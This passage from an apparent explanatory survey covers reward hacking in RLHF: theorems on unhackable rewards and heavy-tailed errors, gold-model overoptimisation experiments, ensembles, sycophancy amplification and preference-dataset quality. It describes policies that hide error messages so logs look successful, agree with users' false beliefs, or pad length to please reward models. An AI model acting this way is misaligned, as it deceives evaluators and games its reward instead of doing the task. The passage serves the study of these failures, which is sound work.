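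Evaluators can't always get round this by answering more cleverly. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which no pattern of choices would lead RLHF to the best policy, because two outcomes that look identical must receive the same learned reward. An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly could give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out the policy's average reward. But real evaluators don't know the policy that well, and it changes during training.

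### When comparisons reveal the true reward

The obvious repair is to tell the reward model what evaluators can see and what they believe. It can then treat each judgement as a verdict on a mixture of possible histories and try to work backwards. Lang and colleagues proved how far this can go. With unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluators' beliefs, the learner can narrow the reward down to

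G + G′ + a constant

where G′ is any change to the rewards that meets two conditions. It must average to zero under every belief an evaluator might hold, so that no judgement changes. And it must be possible to produce it by assigning rewards to individual states of the computer. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. If the only member is zero, the comparisons determine the true reward.

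In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. Stopping after installing Python leaves the same log as going on to install NumPy silently, so the evaluator's choices give only a blend of the two values. But the value of stopping can be calculated from other, unambiguous logs that involve the same states. Subtracting it from the blend gives the value of the silent installation.

In the CUDA example it does not vanish. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, and no other log distinguishes the two cases. Suppose evaluators think the two cases are equally likely. Then adding 4 points to the reward for success with error messages off, and subtracting 4 from the reward for success with them on, leaves every comparison unchanged. But under the altered rewards, hiding errors is worth 5 points and logging them only 1.5. The learner has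 no evidence against the altered rewards, however many comparisons it collects.

In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner given the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small errors about the evaluators' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

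Finding out what evaluators believe is harder. Nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that affect reward. Developers could also pay for full observation in some cases, or let evaluators question the policy about what it did. Questioning the policy requires a reliable way to find out what a model knows, which was still unsolved when Lang and colleagues wrote.

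Evaluators can also be wrong about what the agent will do next. To compare two single steps, they have to imagine how the agent will continue from each. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds the loss, in a simplified setting, when the agent they imagine differs from the real one.

### Rewards that no policy could hack

Skalse and colleagues asked a broader question that applies to any imperfect reward, whatever made it imperfect. They call a training reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. That is, there must be no two policies, π and π′, for which

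J_training(π′) > J_training(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the training reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth 2 points. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room it counts.

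This second reward is safe only while the robot follows a fixed plan, and can fail if the robot sometimes acts at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 point of training reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9, even though the second robot earns 1.9 points of true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a training reward can nearly always be hacked. If every randomised policy is available, a training reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. One of their arguments takes a policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both, and flips a weighted coin to decide which to follow. Suppose a third policy is as good as a 40% chance of the best policy under the training reward, but as good as a 60% chance under the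 true reward. Replacing the third policy with a 50% chance of the best one then raises the training reward and lowers the true reward. To rule this out, every policy must be equivalent to the same weighting of the coin under both rewards.

Looking only at policies that already score well, or only at nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. A finite set of policies always has some useful unhackable reward, but this is of little use for language models because their probabilities can vary continuously.

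The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A tiny loss of true reward counts as much as a disaster. The definition also counts cases that nobody would worry about, such as a dishwashing robot whose reward fails to credit it for solving climate change. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* avoids much of this, because it counts hacking only if the best policy by the training reward does worse than the starting policy:

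J_true(best policy by training reward) < J_true(starting policy)

By this standard, the reward that leaves out the kitchen looks harmless, because it produces two clean rooms and a robot that cleaned one room at random would produce only one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a reward function with further feedback rules out hacking in this weaker sense.

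### Small average errors and large losses

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on responses it was not trained on. Simple arithmetic shows why a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy.

Suppose ordinary responses are worth 1 and the reward model scores them at 1. One in a thousand of the starting model's responses is bad, worth 0 but scored at 2. The average error on the starting model's responses is then only 0.002. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. It produces bad responses about 96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.999 to about 0.04. The average error was small because the starting model rarely wrote bad responses.

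Greater accuracy would help if β stayed the same. If the bad kind of response appeared once in ten million, the ideal policy would produce it only about 0.2% of the time. But halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, to about 485 million, and the ideal policy would produce it 98% of the time. A test set of 100,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of containing even one bad response. So for any fixed penalty, some average error is low enough to be safe, but it may be far too low for any realistic test to confirm.

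If the reward model overrates a kind of bad response only because its training data contained no examples of it, new comparisons of the trained policy's responses would correct the error. But they would reinforce the error if evaluators themselves prefer such responses.

### Errors too extreme for the penalty

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant to limit this kind of damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that it can fail completely when the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. They write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They measure drift by KL divergence, the logarithm in the penalty averaged over the policy's own responses.

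The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the training reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can score arbitrarily high while drifting arbitrarily little from that model. If the true reward is not also heavy-tailed, such a policy earns hardly more true reward than the starting model.

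To see why, suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy can behave like the starting model 99% of the time and choose responses with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. This adds at least 10 to its average score, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead chooses errors above 100,000 in one response out of 10,000, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0024. Choosing even rarer and more extreme errors would give the same gain with even less divergence. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), a light tail, both versions would need a divergence of about 10.

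Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is essential, because feedback that is right on average can still be unsafe to optimise hard. Suppose that errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and further selection for high scores stops finding better responses.

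Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available reward models and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They searched for strings of text that would get extreme scores from one of them. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, for a divergence of more than 13. They couldn't search every possible string, so they didn't rule out heavy tails. They suspect that when training lowers the true reward in practice, the cause is usually dependence between error and quality.

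Developers can prevent this failure by capping the reward, and a pass-or-fail check has a cap built in. But a cap can also distort the goal. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming enormous.

### What more feedback can remove

More comparisons reduce the errors that come from having too few. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the comparisons cover those features well enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) bounds achievable reward by both the number of comparisons and the distance a policy may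 move from its starting model. Some of its proofs use M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. Used this way, the 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries would cover only about 357 responses.

Collecting more comparisons from the same evaluators does not remove a bias they share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proved that whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends, to a first approximation, on whether responses that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than those that don't. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time, and agreement scores 0.2 higher. The ideal policy then agrees 45% of the time with β at 1, and 83% of the time with β at 0.1. The paper proposes subtracting the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing,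 which is 0.2 here. Developers can do this only because they already know which bias to look for.

Knowing where evaluators go wrong can also make data much more useful. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is biased on a fixed share of prompts. If that share is 1%, developers learn nothing about the bias from about 99 out of 100 randomly chosen queries. If they could identify the affected prompts, they would need roughly a hundredth as many queries. That information has to come from outside the comparisons, for instance from experts who check a sample thoroughly.

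Feedback sometimes leaves out how important each comparison is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always pick the most preferred model from wins and losses alone, however many are recorded. If one model does better on a medical question where a false answer would be dangerous, and another does better on a trivial request, the record gives each model one win and doesn't show that the medical question matters more. Evaluators would have to add that information, for example by rating how much is at stake.

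The CUDA example needs a different remedy, because its evaluators already want the right things and know how much they want them, but can't tell from the log what happened. Only a better log, or some other way to find out, would let them distinguish the cases they confuse.

None of these theorems gives the probability that a real training run will hack its reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that two policies exist that the two rewards rank in opposite order, but training may never reach either one. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy with a huge score and almost no drift exists, but they note that training might well produce a different policy. How often hacking occurs depends on how training proceeds, which the proofs deliberately do not address. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers, who trained policies on hand-built faulty rewards in nine settings and found hacking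 in five.

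## Experiments with a known true reward

Researchers have to measure the true reward many times during training to find out whether it falls while the training reward rises. With human evaluators, this would take a huge number of careful judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model in place of the evaluators.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of one of InstructGPT's reward models, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised each policy against one of the smaller models. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters and a few had 6 billion.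 The researchers didn't use the gold score in the optimisation, but they could compute it for any response.

In this design, one model supplies both human approval and the true reward, so the two are identical. If the gold score falls, the smaller model must have failed to reproduce the gold model's scoring.

### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues optimised against the smaller reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, which leaves the policy unchanged. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

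They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, an online discussion of the paper, they explained that they chose this measure mostly because earlier researchers had used it. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Strictly speaking, this formula gives an upper limit. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. The distance d is the square root of the divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, a simple curve fitted each method:

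best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty in RLHF. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means an earlier decline.

If the best-of-n curve has, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero, its starting value, at d = 5. Halving β raises the peak to 2.5 and moves it to d = 5. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for any β above zero, so in this model better data can delay the decline but not prevent it unless β reaches zero.

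The delay can still be very useful. Reaching d = 2.5 takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and reaching d = 5 takes about 200 billion, so nobody using best-of-n selection would ever see the peak at d = 5. Reinforcement learning goes much further from the starting policy, and its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α at 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves that peak from about 2.7 to about 20. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement.

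Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking only at values of n up to 1,000. They then tested it on values up to 60,000, and it still worked.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. If the errors are independent of the true reward and both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any apparent gain is real, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

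### What more data and larger models change

The team generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved very little. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced the gap between it and the training reward.

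Larger reward models also helped. Under reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size of reward model while β shrank as the models grew, so the decline came later. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model sooner. However, the team compared only two policy sizes and thought both policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

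The penalty for drifting from the starting model made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

They found no simple formula for how α and β change with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* returned to the question in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, the researchers recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires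 50 times as many new labels.

A curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line, on which every new comparison would help equally, fitted far worse. The paper's theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by about 2.3. The experiments involved selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed policy, not training one, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

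Another option is to collect comparisons in rounds, so that they stay relevant as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. If β is 0.2 and d is 10, three rounds add about 2.2 over a single round, and three more add about a further 1.4.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested iterated RLHF using a gold reward model as the true reward. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

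### Ensembles and random label noise

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to get more out of the same labels by training five reward models on identical comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. A high score that all five give to a response is less likely to be a fluke of one model.

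They combined the five scores in three ways. One took the average, and another took the lowest score, so that a response scored well only if every model rated it highly. The third took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and the gold model, which had learned from human preferences, had 7 billion. In some runs the team flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among evaluators.

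With best-of-n selection, all three ensembles beat a single reward model. They improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still allowed overoptimisation, because one model that overrates a response can pull the average up. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented any visible decline.

With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods alone only reduced the decline. Adding a small penalty for drift, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. The ensembles also remained effective when the team flipped 35% of the labels or trained for more than three times as long.

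Random flips largely cancel out, so they do less lasting damage than these percentages might suggest. With limited data, though, they hide slight preferences. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, detecting a slight preference takes roughly four times as many comparisons. When Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiments, they had trouble finding any overoptimisation with best-of-n selection until they added label noise.

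In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise also lowered the final gold score of every training method tested. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gentler kind of noise, in which the gold model's label is more likely to flip when two responses have similar scores. About a third of the labels changed, but most of the mistakes were on pairs where choosing wrongly mattered little, and the peak gold score still grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

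Ensembles depend on their members making different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with real human judgements and checked the results with a larger reward model and a separate language model. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. On familiar responses, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

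Ensembles of reward models built on different language models worked better than ensembles built on one, but both kinds missed errors that all their members shared. As a result, summarisers trained for factual consistency wrote too little, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock answer formats. A panel of evaluators has the same weakness when all of them accept the same wrong answer.

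Researchers still build on the cautious approach. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that choosing responses by a pessimistic estimate of their reward gave better gold scores. Its gold model had 13 billion parameters, its reward model 3 billion and its policy 1 billion.

### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

The decline also appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing the decline in reinforcement learning also fit these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

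Many newer reward models are language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about the responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained one with 4 billion parameters to judge better and used it to train a policy of the same size. The policy's gold rating, on a scale like the one used in chess, climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained with the original, untrained judge had a lower peak, but its rating was 542 at the point in training where the other had fallen to 501. With a version of the trained judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the policy reached a higher peak of 961.

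The same paper found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test isn't always the best one to train a policy with. Coste and colleagues had already found that, in one set of their reward models, the one with the worst test loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower loss did. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, predict best-of-n performance well, but the paper describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. Best-of-n selection chooses among responses that the starting policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can move to responses that no fixed test contains.

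A larger reward model still seems to help. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable and results on a general chat benchmark were better.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the largest policy in these studies, with 35 billion parameters, against two reward models trained on human preferences, one for counselling replies and one for short stories. They had no gold model, so they used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. The training reward kept rising, but the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling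 replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

The team then had another language model look for such habits during training and write penalties for them. Scores on both benchmarks peaked higher and fell less afterwards, from 3.92 to 3.80 on the first and from 62.1 to 60.5 on the second. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not stop reward hacking.

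There is some evidence that the decline also occurs when people, rather than gold models, judge the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, human evaluators judged policies from different stages of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning had improved the policy after 79 steps, but after 158 steps its rating had fallen sharply, even though the training reward had risen throughout. With the method the paper proposes, both the rating and the training reward kept rising, so the decline is not inevitable over a training run of that length.

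### What simulated evaluators leave out

Gao and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation of their design. Real evaluators sometimes choose responses that only appear to match what they want, and the team gave the robot hand as an example. A gold model can't reproduce this kind of failure, because the experiment counts whatever response the model scores higher as correct. The gold model was trained on human judgments and may well have picked up people's biases, but the experiment treats those biases as part of the "true" reward.

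In one example from the experiment, the gold score rose even though the answer got worse. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses was "A sponge", the usual answer, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a serious sentence about potholes as a "structural vulnerability", with a gold score of 0.55.

Coste and colleagues printed their final policies' answers to a question about the nearest airport to Seattle. The policy trained with a single reward model gave a long, repetitive answer, and those trained with cautious ensembles gave more readable ones. But one ensemble's policy put the airport about 43 miles away and another's put it about 70 miles east of the city, which can't both be right. The researchers still counted the ensemble answers as strong. The gold scores show that the gold model rated such answers highly, but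 they don't establish that the facts were correct.

Random label noise doesn't fill this gap, because random errors don't favour any particular kind of response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that the noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%. A policy can learn to exploit any part of this noise that follows a pattern.

These experiments therefore test the gap between training reward and human approval much better than the gap between human approval and true reward. To study the second gap, researchers would have to build a bias into the simulated evaluators. For example, they could add a bonus for a confident tone to the gold model's scores when it labels the pairs, and use the score without the bonus as the true reward. Neither more labels nor an ensemble trained on them would remove the preference for confidence.

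## Comparing large and carefully checked preference datasets

In the simulations, one gold model labelled every pair, so the labels followed a single standard. Real preference datasets mix choices by paid evaluators, votes on web forums and judgments by language models. Developers have to decide whether to pay for more pairs or for closer checking of the pairs they have. Researchers usually compare datasets by training a reward model on each one and testing it on a benchmark, a fixed set of pairs in which one response is marked as better. The basic score is the percentage of pairs on which the reward model ranks that response higher.

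Preference pairs are easy to collect. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the samples contained text written by language models. When they trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 popular datasets, the best model averaged 69.4 across seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9. The half-point drop is too small to show that combining the datasets did harm, but combining them clearly didn't help.

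### How Skywork-Reward-V2 sorts its pairs

Liu and colleagues started with 80,000 seed pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a short description covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. Human evaluators then checked pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team called the human-checked labels "gold" and the labels from language models "silver".

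The next step was to train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the team looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool, and took more of them where the reward model had done badly. If the reward model gave probability p to the response that the evaluators preferred, the number of similar pairs was

k = 8 if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

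The team therefore added eight new pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, four for a pair at 60%, and one for a pair at 95%. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing up to eight similar pairs with the evaluators' verdicts, and the team combined the models' votes. It ran this cycle eight times and accumulated roughly a million pairs.

The second stage used no human labour. The team took the best reward model so far and trained another on the human-checked pairs alone. Language models rejudged only the pairs where the best reward model disagreed with the existing label. The team kept labels supported by both the human-trained reward model and at least one of the other judges. This reduced the 40 million pairs to 26 million. For an experimental version, the team also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them back.

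In spot checks, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of the reversals. When the team filtered with two of its older reward models instead, people agreed with only 71% and 60%.

### What the checking added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. After each round of the first stage, they retrained the reward model on all the pairs collected so far and recorded its average benchmark score.

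| Training pairs | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, adding another 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise the reward model's score above the seed model's. Checked pairs kept raising the score, with the largest gains in this stage. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 1.8% of the 16 million pairs (about 290,000), beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Getting those 290,000 pairs took more work than their number suggests, because the team first had to build the whole filtering process.

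A smaller experiment, on the first round only, measured what the evaluators contributed. The seed model scored 71.0. When evaluators saw just the conversation and the two responses, as in ordinary RLHF, their checking raised the score to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had the written descriptions, and 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search and other tools. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1, which could be due to chance.

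So most of the benefit came from letting evaluators find out whether a response was right. A search engine helped them much as the white lines helped the people watching the robot hand.

This kind of checking works best where evaluators can settle the question with a search or a program. About three quarters of the pairs were objective in this sense, and the evaluators gave them priority. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide. On subjective pairs, evaluators without tools matched the gold labels 76% of the time, and guided language models matched them 84% of the time. But the gold labels came from the same protocol that guided the language models, so these figures measure consistency with the protocol more than correctness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who follow a set guideline for each pair may miss minority preferences.

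### What scale can do

The best evidence that quantity helps comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project at Alibaba. The team trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. Both answers in a pair addressed the same question, and the label favoured the one with more net votes.

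Even this project began by selecting data for quality. The team trained a separate model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three forums and tested the models on RewardBench, the first standard benchmark for reward models. The StackExchange model scored 84.4, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, so better judgements from a single subject were more useful than worse judgements from a broad range of subjects.

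The team then tracked test loss, which falls as the reward model gives more probability to the better response. Some tests contained deliberate flaws, such as a factual error in a good answer or a polished answer that didn't address the question. On these tests, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with known answers, only the largest model improved on every test. The model with 7 billion parameters improved slightly on one programming test and on following instructions, but got worse on some harder tests, and the smallest model didn't improve on any. When the models had to predict the subjective preferences of people or of GPT-4, more data didn't help at any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

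Training on more votes also made the model rely less on answer length. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. As training went on, the first figure held steady and the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Voters tended to favour long answers, but the model initially overestimated how much. Removing this excess narrows the gap between training reward and human approval. Any unjustified preference for length among the voters would remain, because it is in the labels.

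Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the subjective tests were at fault. The reward models chose shorter responses as their size and training data increased, while some of the judges in these tests favored long ones. After a correction for style, the largest model did better than the middle-sized one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't improve the results.

Forum votes can also replace some human labels. The team further trained the 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a carefully annotated set of about 7,000 comparisons. On a test of well-written but wrong answers, it scored 83.1 without the forum votes and 89.8 with them. When the further training used 800,000 pairs, it scored 87.9 without the votes and 87.5 with them, so the votes no longer improved the score on this test.

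Three differences between the studies help reconcile these results with the failure of the 12 million unchecked pairs. WorldPM's votes came from one network of sites, chosen because its judgements transferred well, whereas the unchecked pairs came from dozens of sources with different standards. Liu and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, close to the size at which WorldPM gained little on questions with known answers. They also reported an average over several benchmarks, which can hide progress on one kind of test.

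### Measuring a dataset's quality

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed three ways to compare preference datasets and tested them on four public ones. One of these, effective sample size, measures how much a reward model improves as it trains on more of a dataset. More data generally improved performance on new pairs from the same dataset, with the largest gains for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes worsened performance. Training on 10,000 SafeRLHF examples produced better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset. The researchers concluded that relevance to the task mattered more than size. They suggested that anyone releasing a dataset should report how much better a reward model performs when trained on all of it rather than on a 10% to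 25% sample.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of public datasets supports the point about relevance by showing that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and mediocre for most others. One dataset contained 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Of all the datasets compared, it gave the best predictions of such votes, at 69.4%, but it averaged only 61.7 across the seven benchmarks.

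The second measure, noise invariance, is how much of its performance a reward model keeps when researchers flip some of the labels at random. Shen and colleagues found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Suppose evaluators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. After 30% of the labels are flipped, they favor A only 66% of the time, and the fitted difference between the two responses' scores drops from 2.20 to 0.66. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy doesn't change, but a policy trained against it gets a much weaker signal.

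High noise invariance isn't always a good sign either. Guessing is right half the time, so a reward model that never got above 60% accuracy would still keep 83% of its best score if the flipped labels reduced it to guessing. Low noise invariance may just mean that the model had learned more from the dataset to begin with.

If random errors on this scale reduce accuracy so little, they probably don't explain why 12 million unchecked pairs added nothing. Those labels were more likely wrong in consistent ways or contradicted one another. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments that they did not pursue. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models came to rely on superficial features such as text format.

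The last of the three measures, information content, is how different the two responses in a pair are. Shen and colleagues converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted a pair as highly informative if the similarity between the two lists was below 0.8. Training only on such pairs often helped the smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

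A difference in quality seems to matter more than a difference in wording. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the rewards of the two responses. They calculated that a reward model's loss on a limited dataset is likely to be closer to its expected loss in general when these gaps are large and consistent. If evaluators split evenly over a pair, a single label is no better than a coin toss, but if they split 95 to 5, it goes against the majority only one time in 20. Reward models trained on the clearer pairs were more accurate in tests on three open models and also produced better policies.

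This filter would also keep a confident wrong answer that fools 95% of evaluators, because it too shows a large and consistent difference. Liu and colleagues instead looked for pairs that their reward model got wrong or was unsure about, which was worthwhile because they had a separate way to tell which response was better. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) remove unsuitable responses before evaluators see them, which saves human labour.

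### What human data costs and who can see it

Checking preference pairs by hand is slow but need not be very expensive. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, labelled pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and at most about $82,000, excluding the researchers' unpaid time. For others with $50,000 to spend, Liu and colleagues suggest spending half on 50,000 human-checked pairs, at an assumed 50 cents each, and half on 500,000 labels from guided language models, at five cents each.

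Commercial projects spend far more. Lambert describes budgets of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and thinks millions have probably been spent on data that was never used in a final model. Dataset sizes also vary widely. HelpSteer2 has 7,000 comparisons, while one developer used 2.9 million examples and its reward model was still improving, according to Shen and colleagues. InternLM2, another reward model, was trained on 2.4 million unreleased pairs.

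As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all of its human preference data and their collection methods. The largest recent public sets of human preferences come from Nvidia's HelpSteer series. Many new teams avoid the expense of collecting human preferences by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the data behind the leading commercial models. Public data also becomes less useful as models change, because preference pairs work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

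### From a benchmark score to a trained policy

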